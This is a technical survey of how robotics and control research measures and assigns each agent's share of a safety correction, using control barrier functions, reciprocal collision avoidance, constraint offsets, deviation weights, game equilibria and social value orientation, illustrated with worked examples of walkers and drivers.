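# Measuring how people and machines share responsibility for keeping an interaction safe

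## What it means to be responsible for a deviation

When several people or machines move through the same space, their safety usually depends on what all of them do. Responsibility allocation is the study of how they divide the work of staying safe, including who slows down, who swerves and who carries on as planned. Most of the research is in robotics and control engineering, and its examples come mostly from driving and walking. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its own movements, such as a driver, a pedestrian or a delivery robot.

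The usual example is a lane swap. Two drivers on a highway each want the lane the other is in, and if both steer across, they collide. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) illustrates two ways to avoid the collision, but there are many more. The car on the left could brake and move in behind the other, the car on the right could do the same, or both could slow down a little, in any proportion.

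A driver's desired control is the action the driver would take if the other car were not there, where a "control" is an input such as acceleration or steering. The deviation is the difference between the desired control and the action the driver takes. The shared safety constraint is a condition on the joint actions of everyone involved. Here, it requires the cars to keep a minimum distance, and neither driver fully determines whether it holds. The needed correction is the amount by which the two desired controls together would break this constraint. An agent's responsibility share is the fraction of the needed correction it makes.

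A driver can deviate a good deal without correcting anything. If a startled driver swerves toward the other car, that driver's share of the correction is negative, and the other driver has to make more than the whole correction. Shares in a real encounter also do not have to add up to one, since two nervous drivers who both brake hard will correct more than they needed to.

A safety constraint does not determine how responsibility for meeting it is divided. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots at the entrance to a narrow corridor, one of them carrying an urgent package. The rule "do not collide" is satisfied if either robot yields, even though delaying the one with the package is worse.

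### Three questions under one word

Remy and colleagues define responsibility as an agent's willingness to deviate from its desired control to accommodate others. Willingness is a disposition, so even a very accommodating driver won't show it when alone on the road. A recording can show how much a driver deviated in one encounter, and a model may or may not be able to infer the driver's willingness from that.

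A second question is how far one agent caused what happened to another. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, describe a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path, so that the pedestrian slows down to make room. If the robot kept exactly to its intended path, the pedestrian made the entire correction and has a responsibility share of one, even though the robot caused the situation. The responsibility share and the causal measure therefore assign responsibility to opposite parties, and neither is wrong. George and colleagues measure causal responsibility based on how many of the pedestrian's collision-free actions the robot removed by not moving as others would expect.

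George and colleagues note that causal responsibility can be a prerequisite for blame, liability and moral responsibility, but that doesn't make it sufficient for them. A robot that caused a deviation might not be to blame if it had the right of way or was avoiding a child. Judgements of fault usually depend on norms, knowledge and intention as well as causation, and neither a deviation nor a count of removed options captures all of these.

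These senses are easy to confuse. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from drivers' duty to take reasonable care, and observe that a driver generally has more responsibility for not hitting the car in front than the car behind. That is a claim about drivers' duties to each other, but they then estimate each driver's share of responsibility from what drivers did. Someone who always gives way to aggressive drivers will therefore show a large share, even without any duty to take it on.

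Engineers also use "responsibility" in other senses. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) uses responsibility for a constraint to mean the job of enforcing it, which a central calculation assigns among the agents. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use a sense closer to causation. When a team of robots carrying one payload drifts toward an obstacle, a team-level measure of the violation does not show whose actions influenced it most, so they divide the violation among the robots by how sensitive it is to each one's action.

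### Control barrier functions

Defining a needed correction requires a constraint on actions at each moment, but "do not collide" is a condition on where the cars end up. Both Cosner's team and Remy's convert this condition into a constraint on actions using a control barrier function. This function of the state (the positions and speeds of everything involved) is non-negative when the state is safe, and a limit on how fast it may decrease restricts which actions are allowed.

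Car-following is the easiest case. The survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, uses the function

$$h = D - \tau v,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead, $v$ is the follower's speed and $\tau$ is the minimum headway in seconds. To put some illustrative numbers on it, take a follower doing 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind the car ahead, with a headway of 1.8 seconds. Then $h = 40 - 36 = 4$ metres. The states where $h$ is zero or more make up the safe set, and this car is inside it with 4 metres to spare.

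The next step limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If $\alpha(h)$ is half of $h$ per second, our follower may lose up to 2 metres of margin per second. Far from the edge of the safe set the limit is loose, and at the edge $h$ may not fall at all. Earlier versions of the idea required $h$ never to fall anywhere, which is stronger than safety needs. A driver who had once dropped back 100 metres could never close up again.

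The limit on $h$ also limits what the driver can do, because $\dot h$ equals the speed of the car ahead, minus the follower's speed, minus 1.8 times the follower's acceleration. If the car ahead is going 2 metres per second slower, $h$ is already falling as fast as allowed, so the follower must not accelerate. At a distance of 60 metres, the follower may accelerate at up to about 5.6 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. At 36 metres, on the edge, the follower must brake at about 1.1 metres per second squared.

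The same works for any system whose dynamics have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with state $x$ and control $u$. The condition is then

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \geq -\alpha(h(x)),$$

which is linear in $u$. It cuts the space of possible controls along a flat boundary and permits everything on one side. For the lane swap, Remy and colleagues draw an ellipse around the other car, about five times as long as it is wide, and count a state as safe when the first car's centre lies outside it. Steering and braking alter acceleration at once but position only later, so they use a higher-order version that applies the rate limit in two stages.

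A safety filter puts this condition to work. It takes a desired control $u_{\text{des}}$ from a person or a planning program and finds the nearest permitted one:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated such filters on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In the example at 40 metres, the filter reduces a follower's requested acceleration from 1 metre per second squared to zero, a deviation of 1, but leaves a request to brake unchanged.

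### What the guarantee requires

This approach is attractive because of a theorem. If $h$ is a valid control barrier function, a system that starts in the safe set and always uses permitted controls never leaves it. The theorem also requires that the gradient of $h$ not vanish on the edge of the set and that the control vary continuously with the state. If noise or modelling error pushes the system out anyway, controls that satisfy the same inequality drive it back toward the set.

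"Valid" means that every state in question has at least one permitted control, which depends on what the machine can physically do. Suppose the car ahead is 10 metres per second slower and our follower is on the edge of the safe set. The condition then requires braking at about 5.6 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 4, no permitted control exists, so the filter cannot return one. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this kind of conflict between safety and actuator limits in linear systems. One remedy in the 2019 survey is to pick an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as hard braking, and keep in the safe set only the states from which it works. This makes the safe set smaller, but the guarantee then holds within the machine's physical limits.

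The model of the dynamics also has to be accurate. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 in fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. (Their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving the minimisation above.) The filter kept the jet out of forbidden airspace and above its altitude floor, but the measured g-load slightly exceeded its limit in some tests. The team had capped the commanded load, relying on a simple model of how the aircraft follows commands, and the real actuators were more complicated.

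Much of this matters less for measuring responsibility, though. Remy and colleagues let their model break the constraint at a penalty, and argue that losing the guarantee is not a problem because they are analysing how much people deviate, not controlling anything. That seems right, but the constraint must still be one that people actually respected. Otherwise the needed correction will be misleading, even if the theorem is sound.

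### One constraint, two agents

In the car-following example, only the follower's control entered the condition, so the follower had to make the whole correction. When two agents' controls enter one condition, they can share the correction, and we can ask how much each contributes. Remy and colleagues give a simple example with two agents on a line who must stay at least 1 unit apart, using the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2 - 1$ and $\alpha(h) = h$. Suppose the agents are two people 2 metres apart, walking toward each other, and each wants to go at 1 metre per second. The function equals 3 and falls by 4 per second for every metre per second of closing speed, so the closing speed may be at most 0.75 metres per second. The two people want a closing speed of 2 metres per second, so the needed correction is 1.25 metres per second.

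Both could slow to 0.375, or one could keep going at full speed while the other backs away at 0.25. Either choice satisfies the safety condition equally well. Running the ordinary filter on the pair, as though one machine steered both, gives the even split only because it penalizes each person's deviation equally. The safety condition doesn't require equal penalties, so choosing them is an assumption about fairness or convenience.

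One could avoid the question by having each agent guard against the worst the other might do. Cosner and colleagues point out that this keeps the safety guarantee but tends to produce overcautious behaviour or no feasible plan. In the example, if either person could approach at 1.5 metres per second, each must retreat at 0.75, so both stay safe but neither makes progress. Both can make progress if each relies on the other to take a share of the responsibility, but then each must actually take that share.

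### From equal shares to learned ones

Robotics began by splitting responsibility evenly. In 2008, *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, by van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, addressed robots that swerved fully out of each other's way, saw the path clear, swerved back and repeated the cycle. It had each robot make half the change, and it already allowed other splits where one agent had priority. Cosner and colleagues (2023) learned shares from real driving data instead of fixing them in advance. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed their causal measure in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*. In 2024, Remy's team inferred shares from people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, by Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), used recordings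 of a real intersection to replace the single estimate for each scene with a distribution over possible shares. The most recent work, by Cao and colleagues in October 2026, sets human behaviour aside and chooses shares that raise the group's total reward, in tasks ranging from building energy use to an inventory network of 400 agents. Their "share" is the fraction of a common penalty applied to each agent during training, so it causes deviation rather than measuring it.

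No one in this line of work has observed a true share of responsibility. Remy, Chang and Leung say that no ground-truth labels exist, and they test their model by how well the movements it implies match the recorded ones. The desired control is also hidden, because a recording contains only what people did.

The same footage of the two walkers can give different shares of responsibility, depending on the speeds they wanted and the permitted rate of decrease. Suppose a camera records the first at 0.5 metres per second and the second at 0.25. If both wanted to walk at 1, the first made 40 per cent of the needed correction and the second made 60. If the second was a stroller who wanted to go at 0.5, the needed correction shrinks to 0.75, and the first made two thirds of it. If both wanted to walk at 1 but the permitted rate of decrease is doubled, the needed correction is only 0.5. The first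 walker alone made all of it, and the second added a correction one and a half times the needed amount.

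## Writing each agent's share into the safety constraint

Engineers settle who makes the needed correction by adding a number for each agent to the calculation. They have defined these numbers in several ways that look alike but mean different things. A small example shows the differences.

Two people face each other on a line, the left walker at 0 metres and the right walker at 1.5, and they must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each wants to walk toward the other at 1 metre per second. The barrier function is again $h = (x_1 - x_2)^2 - 1$, and it may fall at a rate equal to its own value. Here $h$ is 1.25, and it falls by 3 per second for every metre per second of closing speed, so the condition is

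$$u_1 - u_2 \leq \frac{1.25}{3} \approx 0.417,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two velocities, positive to the right. The desired velocities are 1 and −1, which close the gap at 2 metres per second. The needed correction is therefore 1.583.

### Half each

The half-and-half rule began with velocity obstacles. A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make it collide with another robot if the other kept its current velocity. Van den Berg and colleagues had each robot choose the average of its current velocity and one outside the obstacle, which stops the robots from swerving back and forth. When two robots need a relative sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second to clear each other, each contributes 0.2. If either straightened out, they would be on a collision course again, so both keep their new velocities.

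The proof of safety requires both robots to pass on the same side. They do this without communicating if each chooses the permitted velocity nearest to its current one. The theorems also hold for unequal splits, where one robot takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the change and the other takes $1 - \alpha$.

A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), turns the rule into a linear constraint on each robot. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) describes ORCA as finding a change in relative velocity that keeps the pair apart for at least a chosen time, with each robot making at least half of that change. The walkers on the line have 0.5 metres to spare. If the chosen time is 1.2 seconds, they can close at 0.5/1.2, or 0.417, metres per second, which happens to match the barrier condition. Each walker gives up 0.792 metres per second and moves forward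 at 0.208.

*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that barrier methods in which each robot computes its own action usually divide the work evenly, which assumes that all the robots can manoeuvre equally well. The ORCA-FLC paper calls equal responsibility unrealistic and resets the shares at every time step. *AVOCADO* (2024) replaces the equal split with a degree of cooperation $\alpha$ for each agent the robot meets, and the robot makes at least $1 - \alpha$ of the change needed to avoid a collision. Setting $\alpha$ to one half gives ORCA, and setting it to zero treats the other agent as an obstacle that will not react.

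### An offset for each agent

Cosner and colleagues split the barrier condition itself. Write the joint condition for $N$ agents as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i u_i + c \geq 0,$$

where $a_i$ is the constraint coefficient of agent $i$, meaning how much one unit of that agent's control raises the rate of change of $h$. The term $c$ collects everything that does not depend on anyone's control: the permitted decrease, plus the rate at which $h$ would change if nobody did anything. Each agent then gets its own condition,

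$$a_i u_i + \frac{c}{N} \geq \gamma_i,$$

with a constraint offset $\gamma_i$ that may depend on the whole scene. Zero means an even split, a positive offset means the agent must do more, and a negative one means it may do less.

The safety proof takes a few lines. Suppose every agent meets its own condition. Adding all $N$ of them gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i u_i + c \geq \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i.$$

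If the offsets sum to zero or more, the left side is at least zero, which is the joint condition. By the ordinary barrier theorem, the whole system then stays in the safe set. Only the sum matters, so one driver can have a very negative offset as long as the others make up for it. But the proof assumes that every agent meets its own condition. If one driver doesn't, the others can meet theirs and still crash.

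On the line, $a_1$ is −3, $a_2$ is 3 and $c$ is 1.25. With zero offsets, each walker may approach at up to 0.208, the same limit as under ORCA. With an offset of +1.425, the left walker must back away at 0.267 or faster, while an offset of −1.425 lets the right walker approach at up to 0.683. The left walker's correction is then 1.267, or 80 per cent of the total, and the right walker's is 0.317.

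Multiplying by a share would be simpler than adding an offset, and Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022) do this in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*. They give each agent a personality score, convert the two scores in a pair into weights that sum to one, and let each agent use the fraction of the permitted decrease given by its weight. An egoistic agent gets a large fraction and so has more freedom.

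However, the formula divides the permitted decrease, so an agent's share of that decrease can differ from its share of the needed correction. If the left walker gets 0.8 of the permitted decrease and the right walker 0.2, they may approach at 0.333 and 0.083. Their deviations are then 0.667 and 0.917, so the left walker makes 42 per cent of the correction and the right walker 58 per cent. The rule can also never make a walker retreat. Even with none of the permitted decrease, the left walker only has to stop, which is 63 per cent of the correction.

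The multiplicative rule has a worse problem once vehicles have momentum. Cosner's team notes that it applies only to systems that stay put when nobody acts. If two cars are already closing too fast, $c$ is negative, and the rule divides the required braking instead of an allowance. An egoistic driver given an 80 per cent share must then do most of the braking, although the weight was meant to have the opposite effect. An offset has the same meaning whether $c$ is positive or negative.

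Cosner's zero offset is "even" only in the sense that it divides the term $c$ equally between the drivers. That term includes the closing speed the cars already have, so the formula splits that speed equally even if one driver's speeding produced all of it.

The earlier paper gives a practical reason to want unequal shares. In a simulated highway merge, Lyu and colleagues found that two vehicles with the same personality deadlocked, whether both were egoistic or both altruistic. In a second simulation, six agents swapped places across a circle. They needed 620 time steps when all were alike, and 415 when each pair contained one egoist and one altruist.

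A set of offsets is usable only if each agent has an available control that meets its own condition, which is stricter than requiring one for the group as a whole. Suppose the left walker is a robot that cannot reverse. Its offset can then be at most 0.625, so a plan that assigns it 1.425 fails even though the right walker has plenty of room to stop. The capability-aware method computes the strongest acceleration each robot can produce along the line that separates the pair. It then uses these limits to find the range of splits both robots can carry out, and moves any split outside that range to the nearest end of it.

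### A weight on each agent's deviation

Remy and colleagues leave the joint condition whole and put the share in the objective. Their filter picks everyone's action at once:

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \lVert u_i - u_i^{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i u_i + c \geq 0.$$

The deviation weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. A higher weight penalises an agent's deviation more, so the agent deviates less. Weights of 0.2 for the left walker and 0.8 for the right produce deviations of 1.267 and 0.317, the same behaviour that the offsets of +1.425 and −1.425 produced.

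Both papers write their responsibility parameter as $\gamma$, but a larger $\gamma$ makes an agent more responsible in Cosner's paper and less responsible in Remy's. The difference is easy to miss because Karen Leung co-wrote both. Lyu's team uses $\gamma$ for the permitted rate of decrease.

The filter in the 2024 paper penalizes breaking the constraint and also puts a small penalty on the size of each control. Otherwise, an agent with a weight of zero could take any action that satisfies the constraint and incur no penalty. The penalty on control size shifts the shares slightly. At a strength of 0.1, the value Remy's team settled on for driving data, it changes the walkers' split from 80–20 to 75–25.

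Offsets and weights gave the same result in the worked case, but one can't generally be converted into the other. Suppose the right walker wants to approach at only 0.3 metres per second. The needed correction falls to 0.883. Equal weights divide this correction in half, so the left walker still advances at 0.558 while the right walker has to back away at 0.142. Zero offsets instead divide the permitted approach in half, so each walker may advance at 0.208, and the left walker makes about 90 per cent of the correction.

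With equal weights, then, an agent gains by wanting more. If the left walker wanted to run, the right walker would have to retreat faster. An offset prevents this by setting what each may do regardless of what either wants. Equal weights are fairer when a strong desire deserves accommodation, as an ambulance driver's probably does, and an offset is fairer when it doesn't, as with a tailgater.

The equivalent offset can even change sign. If the weights stay at 0.2 and 0.8 but the right walker wants only 0.3, the left walker's equivalent offset changes from +1.425 to −0.255. By Cosner's measure, the same weights that made the left walker "more responsible than even" now make that walker less responsible than even. Remy's team left a more rigorous comparison of the two formulations to future work, and this example suggests that no fixed conversion exists, because the conversion depends on the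 desired controls.

The methods also differ in how they handle groups. Cosner's team applies offsets to each pair of vehicles, so a driver can have a lot of responsibility toward the car in front and little toward the car behind. In 2024, Remy's team constrained only the least safe pair in a group. In a later paper, they reject this approach because it leaves out the other pairs, and instead constrain every pair at once (45 pairs for ten agents). Each agent still has a single weight, though, so a driver with a high weight is reluctant to deviate for anyone.

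### Why a weight is not a share

On the line, the left walker's share and the right walker's weight were both 0.8. One agent's share equals the other's weight only when there are two agents and their controls affect the constraint equally.

To see what happens otherwise, let agent $i$ deviate by $d_i$. Its contribution to the correction is $s_i = a_i d_i$, and the penalty for making it is

$$w_i d_i^2 = \frac{w_i}{a_i^2}\, s_i^2.$$

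The filter minimises the total penalty for a fixed total contribution. At the minimum, one more unit of contribution must cost the same whichever agent makes it, because otherwise shifting a little work to the cheaper agent would lower the total. The cost of one more unit is $2 w_i s_i / a_i^2$. Setting this equal for all agents gives

$$s_i \propto \frac{a_i^2}{w_i}, \qquad \text{so agent } i\text{'s share is} \quad \frac{a_i^2 / w_i}{\sum_j a_j^2 / w_j}.$$

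When a control has several components, such as steering and braking, the squared length of the coefficient vector replaces $a_i^2$. The formula leaves out the regularisation term and any limits on the controls.

Suppose two vehicles are near a junction, and each can only change its speed along its own road. The first is heading straight at the other's position. The second is travelling at 60 degrees to the line between them, so a change in its speed has half the effect on the distance. With equal weights, the first vehicle makes four fifths of the correction, because it changes speed by twice as much and each unit of change has twice the effect. For the two to contribute equally, the first would need a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A reader could mistake those weights for a sign that one driver is stubborn and the other accommodating, even though each makes half of the correction.

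The exchange also no longer holds with a third agent. With equal coefficients and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the shares are about 48, 32 and 19 per cent. The shares also depend on the units. If one walker's velocity is in kilometres per hour and the other's is in metres per second, the same two weights give different shares, because the penalty on the first walker's deviation is about thirteen times what it would be in metres per second.

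This is less of a problem for the lane-swap experiments in the 2024 paper. Remy's team modelled both cars with accelerations as controls and made the barrier depend only on the cars' relative position. Both cars therefore have coefficients of the same size, and swapping the weights gives values close to the shares. For a mix of trucks, bicycles and pedestrians, with different controls for each, someone would have to compute the shares separately.

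### Unequal prices in a game

In game theory, each player minimises its own cost, subject to a constraint that depends on what all the players do, whereas the agents in the two formulations so far follow a rule or a joint calculation. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by changing only its own action while still meeting the constraint.

This does not determine the split either. Games with shared constraints usually have many equilibria (*On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*, 2022). On the line, the left walker could stop while the right walker approaches at 0.417, or the reverse. In both cases, neither walker can get closer to the desired speed without breaking the constraint, so both outcomes are equilibria.

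The usual way to pick an equilibrium uses Lagrange multipliers. Each player minimises its own objective plus a multiplier times the shared constraint function. The standard choice, the normalised equilibrium, gives all players the same multiplier. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, scale the multiplier separately for each player and prove that any positive scaling still yields an equilibrium. This is because the scaled multipliers satisfy each player's ordinary optimality conditions, which don't require the multipliers to be equal across players.

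In one of their examples, player one wants $x = 1$, player two wants $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the constraint is $x + y \leq 1$. The needed correction is one half. If player one faces a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined price and player two the rest, the equilibrium is

$$x = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Player one gives up $\alpha/2$, so its responsibility share is $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, player one takes its preferred action and player two adjusts to it.

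Each player's share matches its $\alpha_i$ here because the two players have equally steep cost functions and equal effects on the constraint. If each player's cost function is its weighted squared deviation, the argument in the previous subsection makes contributions proportional to $\alpha_i a_i^2 / w_i$. Quadrupling $\alpha_i$ has the same effect as dividing the player's deviation weight $w_i$ by four. With equal weights, $\alpha$ values in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 again reproduce the walkers' behaviour.

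For the left walker making 80 per cent of the correction, the numbers are as follows.

| Formulation | Symbol | A larger value means the agent does | Left walker's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the change (van den Berg and colleagues) | $\alpha$ | more | 0.8 |
| Constraint offset (Cosner and colleagues) | $\gamma$ | more | +1.425 |
| Deviation weight (Remy and colleagues) | $\gamma$ | less | 0.2 |
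| Fraction of the price (Pustilnik and Borrelli) | $\alpha$ | more | 0.8 |
| Fraction of the permitted decrease (Lyu and colleagues) | $\omega$ | less | out of reach |

Giving agents equal multipliers on a shared safety constraint sometimes leads to strange behaviour, even though it can look neutral. Pustilnik and Borrelli describe a race in which car 3 is ahead of car 2 in the same lane and wants to hold it back so that car 1 wins. With equal multipliers, car 3 drives forward and makes room for car 2. Car 3 would do better by its own objective if it stayed where it was, and a different ratio of multipliers can bring the equilibrium arbitrarily close to that outcome.

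The label "non-normalised" for such solutions needs a caveat. As *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) presents J. B. Rosen's original 1965 definition, a normalised solution requires the players' constraint multipliers to keep fixed proportions, but they need not be equal. Solutions with one fixed ratio between two players therefore fit Rosen's definition, and the newer contribution is to interpret that ratio as a division of responsibility.

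*Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) applies this reading to a simulated person and robot carrying a 3-metre payload, one at each end. The shared constraints keep the two ends the right distance apart and the whole payload clear of obstacles. A single number $\alpha$ sets the person's share of responsibility for meeting these constraints. The program plans one second ahead, carries out the first step and solves the game again. The robot can move at up to 3 metres per second and the person at up to 1.5.

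When both follow the game's solution and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the person walks almost straight to the goal and the robot takes a longer route. At 0.5, they share the effort more evenly. With an obstacle in the way, the equal split requires the person to take a complicated path that the researchers think nobody could follow reliably in real time.

Their most informative test drops the assumption that the person cooperates. The simulated person follows a preset route with random jolts and never responds to the robot, while the robot keeps solving the game. Over 200 runs for each setting, the pair avoided the obstacles in 75 per cent of runs with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 73 per cent at 0.1, 71.5 per cent at 0.3 and 59.5 per cent at 0.5. The first three figures are too close to distinguish with 200 runs, but the drop at 0.5 is clear. The robot's average acceleration was also lowest at 0.05, at 3.76 metres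 per second squared against 4.07 at 0.5, the equal split. The robot used slightly less effort when it took on more of the responsibility, apparently because it reacted earlier instead of waiting for the person to help.

This is good evidence that a robot should not rely on a partner for half the correction when that partner supplies none, but weak evidence about people, who usually respond when a robot drags their end of a table toward a pillar. Even the best setting failed in a quarter of the runs.

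### Weighting other people's welfare

An older idea from psychology, social value orientation, also puts a number on how accommodating someone is. It describes how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$, so that driver 1 maximises

$$\cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2,$$

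where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward and $r_2$ the other driver's. At 0 degrees the driver is purely egoistic, at 45 degrees prosocial, with equal concern for both, and at 90 degrees purely altruistic. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from the other's loss.

The rationale is that models of selfish drivers mispredict ordinary driving. A purely selfish driver would never brake to let an oncoming car turn left, but people often do. Psychological studies classify about half of people as prosocial and about 40 per cent as individualistic. Schwarting's team tested the idea on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101, predicting each car's movements from a game between the drivers. Compared with a model that treated each car in isolation, a game with egoistic drivers cut the squared prediction error by about 5 per cent, using the best fixed angle cut it by 18 per cent, and estimating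 the angles during the encounter cut it by 25 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the social term rather than the game.

In one special case, the angle determines the responsibility share. Suppose the walkers care only about their squared deviations, and the left walker decides for both. The angle then sets the deviation weights, $\cos\varphi$ on the left walker's own deviation and $\sin\varphi$ on the other's, so the left walker's share is $\sin\varphi / (\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi)$. An angle of 45 degrees gives an even split, and 76 degrees gives the left walker the familiar 80 per cent.

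The main objection is that real rewards contain much more than deviation. In Schwarting and colleagues' model, they can include delay, comfort, the distance between cars and progress toward the goal. Remy and colleagues argue that a weight on such a mixture is hard to read as responsibility for safety. An egoistic driver still brakes for a truck, because a crash would be bad for the driver too, and may make the whole correction without caring about anyone else. They also object that the method needs the other drivers' reward functions, which are hard to recover from behaviour, and that it is unclear how to extend one angle to several other people. In 2026 Remy and colleagues added that the method assumes people choose nearly optimally for their objectives, which rules out models that only copy what drivers do.

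The first objection seems the strongest. The other two main objections also apply partly to the responsibility models. A deviation-weight model doesn't need a full reward function, but it needs each driver's desired control, and Remy's team wrote those by hand. It also describes people's actions as the solution to a minimisation problem, even if nobody has to solve it in their head.

Responsibility share and social value orientation measure different things. Suppose the right walker carries a heavy box, so that each unit of squared deviation is four times as burdensome for that walker. A left walker at 45 degrees, who has equal concern for both, now makes 80 per cent of the correction. A left walker at 76 degrees makes the same share when the right walker carries nothing. Social value orientation can distinguish the considerate left walker from the self-sacrificing one, but only if the observer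 knows about the box.

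## Choosing the desired behaviour that deviations are measured from

A recording rarely shows what people wanted, so an analyst has to choose a desired control for each person. Suppose a camera films the two walkers 1.5 metres apart, with the left one backing away at 0.267 metres per second and the right one advancing at 0.683. If both wanted to advance at 1 metre per second, the left walker's share is again 80 per cent. But if the left walker only wanted to stand still, that walker deviated from the desired speed by 0.267 metres per second instead of 1.267. The total correction needed from both walkers then falls to 0.583, and the left walker's share falls to 46 per cent.

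### Wanted to, or had to

Cosner and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling whether an agent acted as it did because it wanted to or because it had to. A single action isn't enough to tell. In the deviation-weight model, any desired velocity above −0.267 fits the left walker's movement exactly, given a suitable weight. The table is based on the assumption that the right walker wanted to advance at 1 metre per second, and it leaves out the small penalty on control size.

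| Left walker's desired velocity (m/s) | Needed correction (m/s) | Left walker's share | Left walker's deviation weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.083 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.583 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.583 | 88% | 0.12 |

All four rows reproduce the footage with zero error, so goodness of fit is no help in choosing between them.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. It infers an agent's aims by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, call this ill-posed, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything explains it, since every action is then equally good.

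Unknown constraints make desired behaviour harder to infer, because an agent may avoid a place either because it is forbidden or because the agent has no reason to go there. Shah and colleagues simulated travellers crossing a six-by-six grid. Some preferred grass and others rock, and none were allowed to cross water. From 20 unlabelled routes, their method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some ordinary tiles that nobody had visited. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found that such methods tend to mark everything the experts didn't do as forbidden, and that demonstrations of varied tasks reduce the problem. Similarly, a driver who never wanted a gap in traffic can look like one who gave it up.

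The constraint is easier to infer when we know what the agent wants. In the main setting of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), the reward is known, and the method generates variations on an expert's behaviour that would have earned a higher reward. The expert presumably avoided these variations because they violated a constraint, so the method uses them as examples of forbidden behaviour.

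*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer can locate a round obstacle of known size from a single moment, given both the action a robot planned and the action it took after its safety filter intervened. The deviation points directly away from the obstacle, and a quadratic equation gives the distance. This requires that the constraint is active and that the robot can move in enough directions. The robots in the paper can work out each other's planned actions because they share a goal, but someone watching human drivers usually can't tell what each driver planned to do.

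A longer recording can distinguish the two explanations, provided that the desired velocity and the share of the correction stay the same throughout. Suppose the recording also shows the walkers a moment earlier, when they were 2 metres apart and the safety condition allowed a closing speed of 0.75 metres per second. A left walker who wanted to advance at 1 metre per second and made 80 per cent of the correction would have been standing still. One who wanted to stand still and made 46 per cent would already have been backing away at 0.11 metres per second. This evidence is weaker for models that let the share vary freely with the scene.

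### Constant velocity and free-road speed

The simplest baseline assumes that each agent would have kept its current velocity. It requires no knowledge of anyone's goals, but it misses adjustments that agents have already made for others. Suppose a driver slows from 30 to 25 metres per second to let someone merge, then follows at 25. The deviation drops to zero as soon as the braking ends, even though the driver would still rather be doing 30.

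Measuring from a free-road speed avoids this by comparing each driver's speed with the one they would choose on an empty road. In their 2026 intersection study, Remy and colleagues gave every car a desired speed of 10 metres per second, the highest speed in the scene, which cars reached as they left the junction. Predictions of movement one second ahead that used only this baseline were off by more than a metre 49.3 per cent of the time. Adding learned responsibility weights reduced this to about 9 to 10 per cent.

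The poor prediction isn't necessarily a fault, because the model is supposed to explain why people depart from the baseline. However, this baseline also counts slowing for a corner or a stop line as a deviation, even though the driver may not be accommodating anyone.

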